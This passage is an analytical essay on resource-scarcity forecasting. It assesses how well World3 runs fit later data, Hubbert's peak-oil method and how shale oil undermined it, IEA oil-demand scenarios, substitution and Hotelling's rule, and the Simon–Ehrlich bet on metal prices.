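Several researchers have argued that the standard run is succeeding as a forecast. Turner's 2008 paper compared three World3 scenarios with independent data on eight variables for 1970 to 2000. The scenarios were the standard run, a "comprehensive technology" run in which all the technical improvements arrive together, and a "stabilised world" run in which society also ends growth on purpose.

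Turner measured the gap between model and data in 2000, both in the value of each variable and in how fast it was changing. He also averaged the gap over the whole period with a standard statistic, the normalised root mean square deviation:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

If the data average 100 and the model is always off by 10, the NRMSD is 10%. Turner regarded gaps of up to 20% in value and 50% in rate of change as within the uncertainty. For the standard run he found these differences from the data:

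| Variable | Value in 2000 | Rate of change in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | +25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | −15% |
| Death rate | +40% | +70% |
| Food per person | −5% | −30% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +10% |
| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +25% to +470% |
| Pollution | +15% | +80% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | +80% to +415% |

The normalized root mean square deviation was below 20% for every variable except the death rate. The other two scenarios matched the real world much less closely. The comprehensive technology run had twice as much food per person as the real world and less than half the pollution.

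This is a good result for food, industry and population, given that the model was built in the early 1970s. But the fit is loosest for resources, whose depletion causes the model's collapse. In 2000 the model was using up its stock about two to five times as fast as the world was. The range is wide because no one knows how large the original stock was. Turner counted only energy, on the assumption that metals would not run short. His low estimate of the original stock left out most of the coal and implies that 76% remained in 2000, while his high estimate was mainly coal and implies that 91% did.

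Turner's 2014 paper extended most of the data to 2010 and again found that the standard run fitted best. He concluded that the world economy appeared to be close to collapse.

A Harvard master's student supervised by Turner then repeated the exercise with newer data, expecting the same result. Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, used the 2004 version of World3 and ten variables, adding human welfare and the ecological footprint (a measure of how much of nature's capacity people use). She kept Turner's measures and thresholds but included a scenario he had left out, in which resources are doubled and pollution causes the collapse. She then counted how often each scenario was the closest fit, allowing ties. Comprehensive technology was closest seven times, doubled resources six, the standard run four and the stabilised world three. The thesis became a journal article with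 the same title, Herrington (2021), published under the name she now uses.

So the scenario that fit best in Turner's comparison came third in Branderhorst's. Of the two ahead of it, the one with doubled resources ends in a steep collapse, and the one with comprehensive technology, in its 2004 version, ends in a moderate decline. Branderhorst could not tell which of these two the world was following because they hardly differ before 2020, and she warned that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

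She also found two errors in all four scenarios. They had the death rate already rising, but in the data it was not. They also had food per person falling while the actual supply was growing, although her food data ended in 2013.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) looked for the parameter values that make World3 best fit the data, most of which covered the previous 50 years. A computer program varied 35 parameters one at a time and kept the changes that reduced the average normalized root mean square deviation (NRMSD) across eight variables. This average, weighted by data quality, fell 18%, from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272. The recalibrated model still collapses because of resource depletion, between 2024 and 2030.

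This is weaker support for the standard run than it seems. The program raised labour force participation from 75% to 102%, which is impossible, and lengthened the delay before pollution does harm from 20 years to more than 110. Allowing such values can improve the fit without making the model more realistic.

The date of the collapse depends heavily on the size of the resource stock, which the program set 30% above the standard run's. But its only resource data were figures on fossil fuel consumption, which do not show how much is left. When Nebel and colleagues started the search from twice the standard run's stock, the result was different and the total error was slightly smaller than when they started from the standard stock.

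### Why a good fit says little about collapse

All these comparisons share a difficulty that comes from how World3 handles depletion. The model assigns 5% of industrial capital to extraction until about half of the original resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 50% when 30% of the resources remain. Depletion affects the rest of the model only through this share. Two runs that differ only in the size of the stock therefore produce identical figures for population, food and industry until the smaller stock is about half gone. In the standard run, that happens early in the 21st century.

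Data for 1970 to 2000 therefore can't distinguish a world with the standard run's resources from one with twice as many, except through estimates of what remains in the ground, which are the weakest data. Turner's comparison could reject the runs in which the world cut pollution per unit of output by three quarters in 1975, but everyone already knew that hadn't happened. The data also can't rule out a model without a collapse, such as one in which technology improves steadily, because population, food and industry could all rise over those decades in that model too.

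The team's comparison with a thrown ball is misleading here. A ball slows from the moment it leaves the hand, so a few early measurements are enough to work out when it will fall. In World3, the force that ends growth is almost absent until late in the rise, so early measurements are much less useful for predicting when growth will end.

Turner answers that the parts of World3 interact so closely that a serious flaw in one would spread to the others and spoil the match. This argument is reasonable for the parts that operate during growth, such as the links between income, births and food, but it does not extend to thresholds the world has yet to cross. Turner partly conceded this in 2008, when he wrote that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or independent evidence that the thresholds are accurate.

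In 2014 he looked for such evidence in the oil industry. The energy return on investment is the energy a fuel supplies divided by the energy spent obtaining it. If extraction machinery uses about as much energy as other machinery of the same value, the share of capital used for extraction is roughly one divided by this return. Published estimates for oil were between 10 and 20, which implies a share of 5% to 10%. World3 assumes about the same share when half of the resources remain.

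Checking the mechanism directly is a better test than comparing more curves. But Turner's figures correspond to the point where World3's share has barely begun to rise, so they do not show that it will ever reach 50%. They also cover only oil, while the model's stock includes every fuel and metal.

Defenders add that changing World3's assumptions shifts the date of the collapse but not the overall pattern. Critics had shown that changing three industrial parameters by 10% from 1970 onwards altered the model's output considerably. Turner repeated the test and found that the changes delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. He also tested the assumption that better technology would keep extraction cheap until only about a tenth of the resources remained. This delayed the collapse by one to two decades and made it steeper.

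This is a fair defence against the complaint that World3 is too sensitive to trust, but it applies only to improvements that eventually stop. The Sussex group's continuing improvements could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The defence also makes the dates much less useful, because if modest changes in the assumptions can move the collapse by 20 years, a run that places it in 2030 is weak evidence that it will happen then.

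Nebel and colleagues consider their model valid only while the curves are rising and write that the timing of the peak cannot be relied upon. But *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a blog post from about two years later, describes the recalibration as a tool for predicting the date. *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, by another blogger who usually insists that models are not predictions, suggests that it may soon be possible to forecast a collapse as one forecasts the path of a tropical storm. A third post, *Limits to Growth Update*, reports a new evaluation which found that the book had the direction right, but that events are coming later and more gradually. If so, the standard run's dates are already wrong.

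### What would decide the matter

The different versions of the forecast fall due at different times:

| Version | What should happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run, as Turner reads it | Industrial output per person falls | From about 2015 |
| | Death rate rises | From about 2020 |
| | Population falls by about half a billion per decade | From about 2030 |
| Recalibration by Nebel and colleagues | Collapse caused by resource depletion | 2024 to 2030 |
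| Doubled resources and comprehensive technology, 2004 version | Farm output, industrial capital and welfare decline | By about 2050 |
| The book's general conclusion | Growth in population and industry ends | By 2072 |

Turner's date, the earliest of these, passed without the decline. Eight years later, in 2023, Nebel and colleagues found that industrial production was growing more slowly but had not yet begun to fall. An article on Resilience puts that decline in the mid-2020s and the fall in population in the mid-2030s. The Limits to Growth team said it was not predicting exact dates, so a difference of ten years is perhaps to be expected, and a fair test should allow the standard run until about 2035.

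The death rate is harder to use as a test. Nebel and colleagues note that in 2020 it rose for the first time since 1964, and that measures of human welfare and education also fell around then. But that was the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and they acknowledge that World3 can't reproduce such short shocks. The death rate also rises as a population ages, even if people are living longer. Falling life expectancy would be better evidence, especially if the decline lasted for years and food per person fell too.

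A fall in population would not be enough to confirm the standard run either. In 2008 Turner extended the trends in births and deaths and found that they might meet in 2030, give or take a decade, mostly because births were falling. Population would then stop growing at about the time it peaks in the standard run, but at a higher level. In the standard run, population falls because the death rate rises. If actual population peaks in the 2030s because couples are having fewer children, the standard run's date will be about right but its explanation will be wrong.

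The most direct evidence would come from mines and oilfields. If the standard run is correct, extraction should take a rapidly growing share of the world's investment, and industrial output per person should fall as a result. If by 2035 that share is still small and output per person is higher than in 2020, both the standard run and the recalibration will have failed. Defenders could still point to the run with doubled resources, which the team had already published in 1972. But pollution causes the collapse in that run, so the oil and metals that made the book famous would no longer be part of the case.

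## Hubbert's curve and the peak in oil production

Oil geologists had a simpler way to forecast scarcity than World3, with no assumptions about farms, pollution or birth rates. They tried to predict when oil output would peak, which happens before the oil runs out. As people extract oil from a field, the underground pressure falls and the wells bring up more water, so output declines for years or decades before the owners abandon the field. A country can pass its peak with about half of its oil still in the ground. If demand keeps growing after that, buyers have to import more, pay more or use something else.

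Oil production can peak decades before the oil runs out. In 1998 the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère noted that the world's reported reserves, 1,020 billion barrels, would last 43 years at the current rate of output, but they expected output to start falling within about ten years. They had refined a method that M. King Hubbert, an American geologist at Shell, first published in 1956.

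### Deriving the curve

*Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) starts from the same arithmetic of growth as Jevons. American crude oil output had grown by 7.9% a year between 1880 and 1930, a rate that no finite deposit could sustain for long. Output starts at zero, rises, and must eventually return to zero. On a graph of yearly output against time, the area under the curve is the ultimately recoverable total, which is all the oil the region ever produces.

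Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand and measured the area under them by counting grid squares. Each square on the American graph stood for 25 billion barrels, so if the ultimately recoverable total was 150 billion, the area under the curve could be only six squares. Past output of just over 50 billion barrels had already filled two. Output was still rising, so the peak lay ahead, but the remaining four squares also had to hold a long decline, because old fields yield their oil slowly. Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that met these conditions without peaking at about 1965.

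He later adopted the logistic equation, which a Belgian demographer had devised, as Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, explains. It gives yearly output P as

P = rQ(1 − Q/K)

where Q is all the oil produced so far, K is the ultimately recoverable total, and r is the rate at which Q grows at the very beginning. The term rQ makes output grow with the industry, since past drilling supplies the money, equipment and knowledge for more. The term in brackets is the share of the oil still to come. At first it is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential, and it shrinks to zero as Q approaches K.

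Output peaks at the point where further extraction stops raising it. The slope of P with respect to Q is r(1 − 2Q/K), which is zero when Q = K/2. Peak output is then r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. Because P is also the speed at which Q increases, solving the equation gives the number of years until the peak:

t = ln((K − Q)/Q) / r

Suppose total recoverable oil (K) is 200 billion barrels, cumulative production (Q) is 50 billion and the initial growth rate (r) is 0.06 a year, roughly the US figures in 1956. Output is then 0.06 × 50 × 0.75 = 2.25 billion barrels a year, and it peaks after ln(3)/0.06 ≈ 18 years. If K is 400 billion instead, the peak comes after ln(7)/0.06 ≈ 32 years, so doubling the total oil delays the peak by only 14 years.

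| | K = 200 billion barrels | K = 400 billion barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Output now (billion barrels a year) | 2.25 | 2.6 |
| Years until the peak | 18 | 32 |
| Output at the peak | 3 | 6 |
| Output 60 years from now | 0.8 | 3.2 |

This made the method look robust. Geologists could disagree widely about K and still roughly agree on the date of the peak, because output keeps growing until then and uses up the extra oil quickly. The 14-year delay assumes that r stays the same. If r is instead set so that both curves start from an output of 2.25 billion barrels, the delay is about 20 years, which is still short for twice as much oil.

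But only the date of the peak is robust to changes in K. Doubling K doubles peak output, and after 60 years the larger total gives nearly four times as much oil per year as the smaller one.

A more serious problem is that K, like reserves, depends on price and technology as well as geology. Suppose drillers in the example have produced 180 of their 200 billion barrels, and output has fallen to 0.06 × 180 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 billion a year. If a new technique then raises K to 400 billion, the equation gives 0.06 × 180 × 0.55 ≈ 5.9 billion, almost twice the old peak. Drillers would need years to reach that level, but output would start rising again.

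Hubbert's 1956 totals included only oil "producible by methods now in use", and he noted that these methods recovered only about a third of the oil underground. By that ratio, a total of 150 billion barrels would leave another 300 billion in the rock. He expected recovery to improve, but too slowly to change the date of the peak much in the next 10 or 15 years.

Geologists had already argued about this at a United Nations conference in 1949. A. I. Levorsen said that an undiscovered oil pool exists only as an idea in a geologist's mind, and that estimates would keep rising as ideas developed. According to Deming, Hubbert called this reasoning "essentially metaphysical" and replied that the amount of oil does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. Hubbert was right about the amount of oil in the ground, but his curve depends on an estimate of how much people will extract, and those estimates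 do grow with knowledge, as Levorsen said.

Hubbert also found a way to do without geologists' estimates. He fitted the curve to past output and let the fit determine the total, as Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* describes. One way to do this is to divide the equation by Q:

P/Q = r − (r/K)Q

On a graph of P/Q against Q, this is a straight line that reaches zero where Q equals K. The method doesn't require guesses about undiscovered fields, but it assumes that past trends will continue, so it can't account for techniques that companies haven't used yet.

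### The American peak and the recovery

Hubbert's main estimate for the United States was 150 billion barrels. He took another geologist's figure of 110 billion for oil on land, raised it to 130 billion because recent output suggested it was too low, and added 20 billion for oil offshore. This put the peak at about 1965. He also calculated that if the estimate were 50 billion barrels too low, the equivalent of eight East Texas oilfields, the peak would come only about five years later, in 1970.

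American output did peak in 1970, and Hubbert became famous for predicting it. He was less accurate about the height of the peak. His larger estimate of the country's total oil implied a peak of about 3 billion barrels a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal, but actual output reached 3.5 billion. Output then fell for 38 years.

The table compares actual output with a logistic curve that has K = 200 billion barrels, r = 0.06 and a peak in 1970. The logistic curve is a substitute for Hubbert's hand-drawn curve and has the same total and peak.

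| Year | Actual output (billion barrels) | Logistic curve (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2008 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2018 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2026, at November's rate | 5.1 | 0.4 |

By 2008 output was already well above the curve. Part of the difference came from Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956 and whose largest fields were still undiscovered. Output began to rise again in 2009 and passed the 1970 peak in 2018. *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* (Blum, 2026) reports a record of more than 14 million barrels a day in November 2026. By 2021 Americans had extracted 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than the whole area under Hubbert's larger curve.

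Deming writes that Hubbert treated 200 billion barrels as an absolute upper limit. Hubbert did not go that far in his 1956 paper, where he only considered what would follow if the estimate were too low. But Deming reports that in 1967, when others thought the country might have three to five times as much oil as it had already discovered, Hubbert still said the total would not exceed 200 billion. The criticism is therefore fair for his later work.

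The 1970 peak falls well short of proving Hubbert's method, although his admirers treated it as proof and a tribute from the National Academy of Sciences called it a "mathematical proof". In 1957 a critic, Richard Gonzalez, wrote that better techniques and new discoveries would make totals of 150 to 200 billion barrels look conservative, and cited an Interior Department figure of 300 billion. Gonzalez was closer to the truth about the total. Yet if K is 300 billion in the example above, the peak comes after 27 years, in about 1983. Since the more accurate total gives a less accurate date, Hubbert can't have got the date right by knowing how much oil there was.

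Hubbert's own examples also showed that a state's oil output can peak more than once. In Ohio, output peaked in about 1896 and then declined slowly. In Illinois, it rose after 1905, fell for some 25 years, and rose again when geologists began using the seismograph in 1937 to look for oil beneath the glacial debris that covers the state. The second peak was about four times as high as the first. Hubbert expected a third round of discoveries in Illinois, from deeper rock. Deming objects that Hubbert then forecast American output as though the whole country would behave like Ohio. In 2019, Ohio's output also exceeded its 1890s peak.

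Campbell and Laherrère answered this kind of objection by arguing that a large region contains many fields of different sizes and ages, whose separate rises and falls usually add up to something like a bell curve. This is reasonable as long as no single invention opens up new oil in many places at once, as one did in the United States after 2008.

While American oil output was still rising, Hubbert correctly predicted that it would peak within 15 years and then go into a long decline. That forecast would have been useful to a government planning its oil imports in 1960, so Deming goes too far in concluding that a single curve had little or no predictive value. The curve failed over longer periods, in which technology had time to change the total amount of recoverable oil.

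### How shale oil changed the total

The new oil came mostly from shale and similar rocks, whose pores are so small and so poorly connected that oil hardly flows through them. Shale oil is ordinary crude trapped in such rock, whereas the "oil shale" in Hubbert's 1956 inventory is a rock that producers have to heat before it yields oil.

A vertical well passes through a layer of shale and drains very little of it. In horizontal drilling, the well goes down, bends gradually until it lies inside the layer, and continues sideways for a mile or more. The crew then pumps in water and sand at high pressure. The water fractures the rock, and the sand keeps the cracks open when the pressure drops, so oil can reach the well.

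Fracturing was decades old by then. Hubbert himself was the first to explain correctly how it works, according to Popular Science's *The Oracle of Oil*. The change came when companies learned to combine it with long horizontal wells and oil prices in the 2000s rose high enough to pay for both. Hubbert's 1956 total did not include this oil because no method then in use could extract it.

The output of a shale well falls steeply within a few years, so companies have to keep drilling new ones, and they do so only while the price of oil covers the cost. American output may therefore peak again, but Hubbert's equation could predict the date only if someone knew how much oil future drillers will be able to reach.

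### The world forecasts

Hubbert estimated that the world's ultimately recoverable oil totaled 1,250 billion barrels. He raised the existing estimate for the Middle East from 155 billion to 375 billion because companies had recently found so much there, and he called the new figure only a rough order of magnitude. He assumed that world output would rise to two and a half times its 1956 level, and drew a curve that peaked in about 2000. Elsewhere in the paper he put the peak within about half a century, or by about 2006.

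Hubbert's total of 1,250 billion barrels was much too low. By the end of 1997 the world had produced just over 800 billion barrels, well past the halfway point of 625 billion, and output was still growing. According to Deming, annual output rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018. Even at the 1997 rate of 23.6 billion a year, the world would have produced all 1,250 billion by the end of 2016.

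Hubbert did not expect a peak in oil to ruin industrial society. He wrote that industrial countries need not run short of liquid fuels, because producers could make them from other, far more abundant fossil fuels. He also thought uranium and thorium could supply industry with energy for much longer. His paper was partly an argument for nuclear power, and he was more hopeful about substitution than many who later used his curve in their warnings.

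Campbell and Laherrère revived the world forecast in "The End of Cheap Oil", which Scientific American published in March 1998. They had spent most of their careers exploring for oil and estimating reserves, first at large companies and then as consultants. In an introduction to Campbell in *Looking back 10 years*, an editor at ASPO-USA, an American peak oil association, wrote that the article had attracted more interest than anything on the subject in the previous two decades and had prepared the way for many books.

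Unlike President Carter, they did not simply divide reserves by consumption. They spent much of the article explaining why they distrusted the published reserves. One reason was that countries used different standards. American companies could report only oil that they were reasonably certain to recover, an amount that a field had about a 90% chance of exceeding. Former Soviet countries reported amounts that a field had only about a 10% chance of reaching. Another reason was that members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) could export more if they declared larger reserves. In the late 1980s six of its eleven members raised their figures by between 42% and 197%, adding 287 billion barrels without any large discoveries to justify the increases.

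Campbell and Laherrère also objected to the way companies dated new reserves. When engineers find that an old field holds more oil than they thought, the increase appears in that year's figures and looks like a new discovery. Campbell and Laherrère moved each revision back to the year the field was found. Dated this way, discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s. In the 1990s companies were finding about 7 billion barrels a year and extracting more than three times as much.

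Campbell and Laherrère estimated that known fields held 850 billion barrels and that 150 billion were still to be found. Adding the 800 billion already produced gives a K of 1,800 billion, so the halfway point was 900 billion. At 23.6 billion barrels a year, the world would reach it in about four years. They allowed more time than this, forecasting that conventional oil output would most probably peak in the first decade of the 21st century and start to decline before 2010. Deming summarises their forecast less precisely, as a peak shortly after 2000.

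They too argued that errors in the total would hardly matter. Another researcher, who assumed 1,550 billion barrels remaining instead of 1,000 billion, still expected a peak within 15 years. One of the most optimistic recent estimates, 2,036 billion, moved the peak only to 2020. This argument has the same weakness as the one based on the logistic equation, since all of these estimates left out most of the oil that higher prices and new methods would make available.

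"The End of Cheap Oil" considered the main ways its forecast might be wrong. It argued that new technology would add little, because most of the apparent improvement in recovery came from correcting earlier underestimates. It accepted that Venezuela's heavy oil and Canada's tar sands were enormous, but doubted that the industry could find the time and money to develop them quickly enough. Its worst mistake was therefore to underestimate how fast the industry could adapt. American output more than doubled in the eleven years after 2008, mostly because of oil from fracked shale, which the article hardly discussed.

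### The dispute over conventional oil

Defenders of the 1998 forecast reply that it concerned conventional oil, the kind that flows readily from ordinary wells, and that conventional output did stop growing at about the predicted time. Popular Science reports that since 2006 all growth in world oil output has come from unconventional sources such as tar sands, biofuels and shale. The price of oil also rose, from less than $20 a barrel in 1998 to a brief peak above $140 in July 2008. Even Fatih Birol, the director of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich oil-importing countries, said that the age of cheap oil was over.

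This is a better record than critics usually allow. In 1998 oil was cheap, and few people expected its price to rise several-fold within ten years. But the record is less impressive when judged by Hubbert's model, in which output follows a symmetrical bell curve. Ugo Bardi, the chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, describes Campbell and Laherrère's article as a re-examination of that model in *Peak oil 20 years later* (2018). A symmetrical bell has no long flat top, and a plateau in conventional output is not the decline they expected before 2010.

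The defence also depends on a distinction between conventional and unconventional oil that the article did not always keep. The caption to its graph of world output says that the line covers both, and that a lasting decline was less than ten years away. A magazine editor may have written the caption, as is common, but anyone who relied on the graph would have expected total output to fall.

The distinction between conventional and unconventional oil matters little to drivers, because fuel from shale runs a car just as well. If every new source counts as unconventional, a forecast about conventional oil can come true without the predicted shortage. The distinction does matter for cost, because unconventional oil is usually more expensive to extract. If the world could get it only at ever higher prices, Campbell and Laherrère would have been right about the important point. But crude was cheaper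 in early 2018 than it had been ten years earlier, in large part because of shale.

Deming overstates the opposite case. He treats 20 April 2020, when the price of an oil futures contract fell to about $30 below zero, as irrefutable evidence of abundance. But he also explains that the pandemic had cut demand so sharply that traders were paying for somewhere to store oil, and the price was back above $100 within two years. A price distorted by a lack of storage is very weak evidence of how much oil is in the ground. The growth of output over several decades is far stronger evidence for his view.

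### From peak supply to peak demand

Output of a fuel can also peak because demand for it falls. Deming cites a 1998 paper by McCabe, who pointed out that Pennsylvania's output of anthracite, a hard coal, closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve although the state still has anthracite. Buyers had switched to other fuels, as buyers of British coal later did. A shortage of supply and a fall in demand can produce the same curve. Prices are more informative, because a shortage normally raises them and a fall in demand normally lowers them.

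Most discussion of peak oil now concerns demand. In the 2024 edition of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios. The scenarios in the 2025 edition were less uniform. Its Stated Policies Scenario includes policies that governments have put forward but not yet fully enacted (Fortune, 2025). In that scenario, demand peaks at 102 million barrels a day in 2030 and then declines gradually, according to Gas Outlook.

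In the 2025 edition, the IEA also brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which assumes no policies beyond those already in place. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that demand in this scenario does not peak before 2050, rising from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050. The IEA said the scenario was worth revisiting now that the pandemic was over. Carbon Brief's *IEA* adds that the agency had been under pressure from the Trump administration.

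OPEC, whose members benefit if others expect demand to last, forecast even higher oil demand, at 123 million barrels a day by the middle of the century. It has since raised its forecast again, according to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026).

The main scenarios changed little in the 2026 edition, even though the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil supplies that year (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). In the Stated Policies scenario, demand is now just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035. The IEA added a case in which governments respond to the crisis by improving efficiency and replacing oil with electricity faster. In that case, demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. Electric vehicles alone displace more than 11 million barrels a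 day.

According to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026), Birol said that none of the scenarios is a forecast. Readers can easily miss this. The summary line of Blum's article, for example, reads only that demand "is projected to peak by 2030", although that depends on which policies governments carry out. A peak in demand could therefore fail to arrive on time, just as the peak in supply did. The IEA's scenarios differ mainly because they assume different government policies, whereas Hubbert's two American dates differed because he tried two estimates of how much oil the country could produce.

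## Why metals and fuels did not run short

World3 had no price signal, and economists think this is the main reason forecasts like it went wrong. When a metal or fuel becomes scarce, its price rises, and people can profit by responding even if they have never heard of the shortage. Mining companies explore more and mine poorer ores. Scrap dealers collect metal that used to go to the dump. Manufacturers use less of the metal in each product or switch to another material. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (2025), stresses that such responses happen at the same time.

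Modest responses to higher prices multiply when they happen together. Suppose a rise in the price of copper leads manufacturers to use 10% less in each product, replace 10% of the remainder with other materials, and buy 10% of what they still need from new sources of scrap. Mines then have to supply only 73% as much copper as before. If exploration also adds 20% to reserves, the reserves last about 65% longer at the new rate of mining, although no single response exceeded 20%.

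Some of these responses are much faster than others. A scrap dealer can respond to a higher price within months, while a new mine takes years to open. One year's figures prove little, but those for 2025 fit this pattern. The average American copper price rose by 14%, according to Flanagan, and recyclers recovered about 160,000 tons from discarded products, up from 140,000 the year before. American mines produced 5% less copper, because several had shutdowns or were digging poorer ore.

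### How reserves grew

Exploration and better mining methods added far more copper to reserves than miners took out. According to the US Geological Survey, reserves grew by 700 million tons between 1970 and 2024, even though miners extracted 712 million. Companies must therefore have added about 1,410 million tons, twice what they mined, or roughly 26 million tons a year. *The Limits to Growth* used an assumption meant to be generous, that the world would eventually find five times the known reserves. For copper, the amount mined since 1970 plus the remaining reserves is already six times the 1970 reserves.

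Oil followed the same pattern. Even Campbell and Laherrère's cautious 1998 estimate of reserves in known fields was nearly twice the 1970 figure, although the world had burned more than the 1970 reserves in the meantime. Much of the increase came from old fields that companies had underestimated, which is a reason not to treat any one year's reserves as the amount people will eventually extract.

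In a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979), the American economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that a useful definition of reserves would count what companies could extract at future prices, once supplies have shrunk, rather than at today's prices. That amount is probably much larger, but no one can look it up because it depends on future prices and methods.

### Replacing copper with aluminium

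Substitution means using a different material, fuel or method to meet the same need. Flanagan, for example, lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cables, car radiators and cooling tubes, and plastic as a substitute in water pipes.

Aluminium conducts electricity about 61% as well as copper, so an aluminium cable needs a cross-section about 1.64 times as large to do the same job. But aluminium is less than a third as dense, so the thicker cable weighs only half as much. At copper's average London price in 2025, about $9,700 a ton, aluminium would have to cost more than $19,000 a ton, far more than it does, before copper became the cheaper conductor.

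Manufacturers still use copper where space is tight, as in most motors, because aluminium wire has to be thicker to carry the same current and needs more insulation. Aluminium is also harder to join reliably. A manufacturer switches to aluminium when the saving on metal exceeds the cost of redesigning the product, so each rise in the copper price makes the switch worthwhile for a few more products. Smelting aluminium takes a great deal of electricity, so switching replaces part of the demand for copper with demand for energy.

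Telephone companies replaced copper wire with optical fibre because pulses of light in glass can carry far more data over longer distances than an electric current in copper. They would have wanted fibre even if copper had been cheap. So some of the adaptation that proved the forecasts wrong was not a response to scarcity or high prices.

### Hotelling's rule and the backstop

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how the price of an exhaustible resource should behave if its owners look ahead. He concluded that in a competitive market, the price minus the cost of extracting one more unit must rise at the rate of interest (Livernois 2009, *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*).

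If oil sells for $60 a barrel and costs $40 to extract, selling a barrel now earns $20, which grows to $21 in a year at 5% interest. The owner will therefore leave the barrel in the ground only if next year's price is at least $61.

If owners expected a price above $61, they would hold oil back, and today's price would rise until they no longer gained by waiting. If they expected a price below $61, they would sell more now and push today's price down. The $20, which economists call a royalty, is what buyers pay for the scarcity of oil rather than for the work of extracting it. In the example, the royalty rises by 5%, but the price rises by only 1.7%.

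The price can't rise for ever, because at some point buyers will turn to something else. In *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (Nordhaus, 1973), the economist who attacked World3 gave the name "backstop technology" to a substitute that draws on a practically unlimited resource. His example was nuclear power. No one will pay more for electricity from oil than the same electricity would cost from the backstop, so the backstop sets a ceiling on the price. It also affects the price long before anyone uses it. If oil costs nothing to extract, the royalty today is

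y = B × e^(−rT)

where B is the cost of the backstop, r is the interest rate and T is the number of years until the oil runs out and the world switches. Suppose the backstop costs $100 per unit of energy, the interest rate is 5% and the switch is 46 years away. The royalty is then about $10. If explorers double the stock of oil, the switch is 92 years away and the royalty is only $1. A new discovery can thus make oil much cheaper today, even though the buyers who need the extra oil may not have been born.

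In *Backstop technology*, Verbruggen finds the concept inspiring but Nordhaus's choice of nuclear power unfounded. The criticism is fair, but the argument works for any abundant substitute whose cost people can estimate. In 1979 Stiglitz described an informed consensus that technologies such as solar power would provide almost unlimited energy at reasonable cost within a hundred years.

Prices have not followed the simple form of Hotelling's rule, which assumes that owners know the future and that extraction costs nothing. Kronenberg (2008) judged that the evidence clearly refutes it. *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2019) presents data on 65 resources going back as far as 1700, and describes the long-term pattern as stable prices and exponentially growing extraction. In its model, mining companies use up reserves by extracting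 and create new ones by investing in better extraction technology. A company that can keep adding to its stock has much less reason to delay sales than Hotelling's owner, whose stock is fixed, so the royalty can stay small for a long time.

### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

Julian Simon, the economist who attacked *Global 2000*, offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Paul Ehrlich, who had written *The Population Bomb*, accepted in 1980 with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They picked $200 worth of each of five metals, or $1,000 in all: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjustment for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would.

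In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to Reason. The basket had lost more than half its value, and all five metals were cheaper after adjusting for inflation.

The bet's terms favoured Ehrlich, who could lose at most $1,000, while Simon could lose any amount. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, compare Simon's position to a short sale, in which an investor sells a borrowed asset and hopes to buy it back for less. They think Simon should have bet on as many resources as possible, because a large basket is more likely than five metals to follow the general trend. But they find that a more varied basket would also have lost value over the same decade, so Ehrlich did not lose just because he chose the wrong metals.

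The choice of decade mattered more. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) concluded in *Luck or skill?* that Simon had been lucky. They repeated the bet with the same five metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. In 25-year bets, he would have won 59.5% of 84, with an average gain of 15%. The decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for the metals, and the decade from 1998 was the best.

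Two earlier re-runs of the bet had favoured Simon. In 2005 McClintick and Emmett looked at the ten decades of the 20th century and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century. In 2008 Perry found that Simon would have won again between 1990 and 2000. Kiel and colleagues object that these studies used only a few of the possible periods and left out the boom in metal prices after 2000.

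But their method makes Ehrlich's results look better than they were. The 99 periods overlap, so one sharp rise in prices can affect ten of them, and the data contain only about eleven separate decades. Averaging percentage gains is also misleading when prices fluctuate. Suppose a metal costs $100, rises to $200 over ten years, and falls back to $100 over the next ten. Ehrlich gains 100% on the first bet and loses 50% on the second, for an average gain of 25%, although the metal costs the same as it did at the start. The result also depends on the end date. In a 2009 draft by Kiel and colleagues, whose data stopped in 2007, the average gain was 10.5%, so adding one year of data raised it by more than two points.

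The bet fairly tested what Ehrlich expected to happen in the 1980s, and he was wrong. As Kiel and colleagues say, it is poor evidence about the long-run trend, but their own figures do not show a rising trend.

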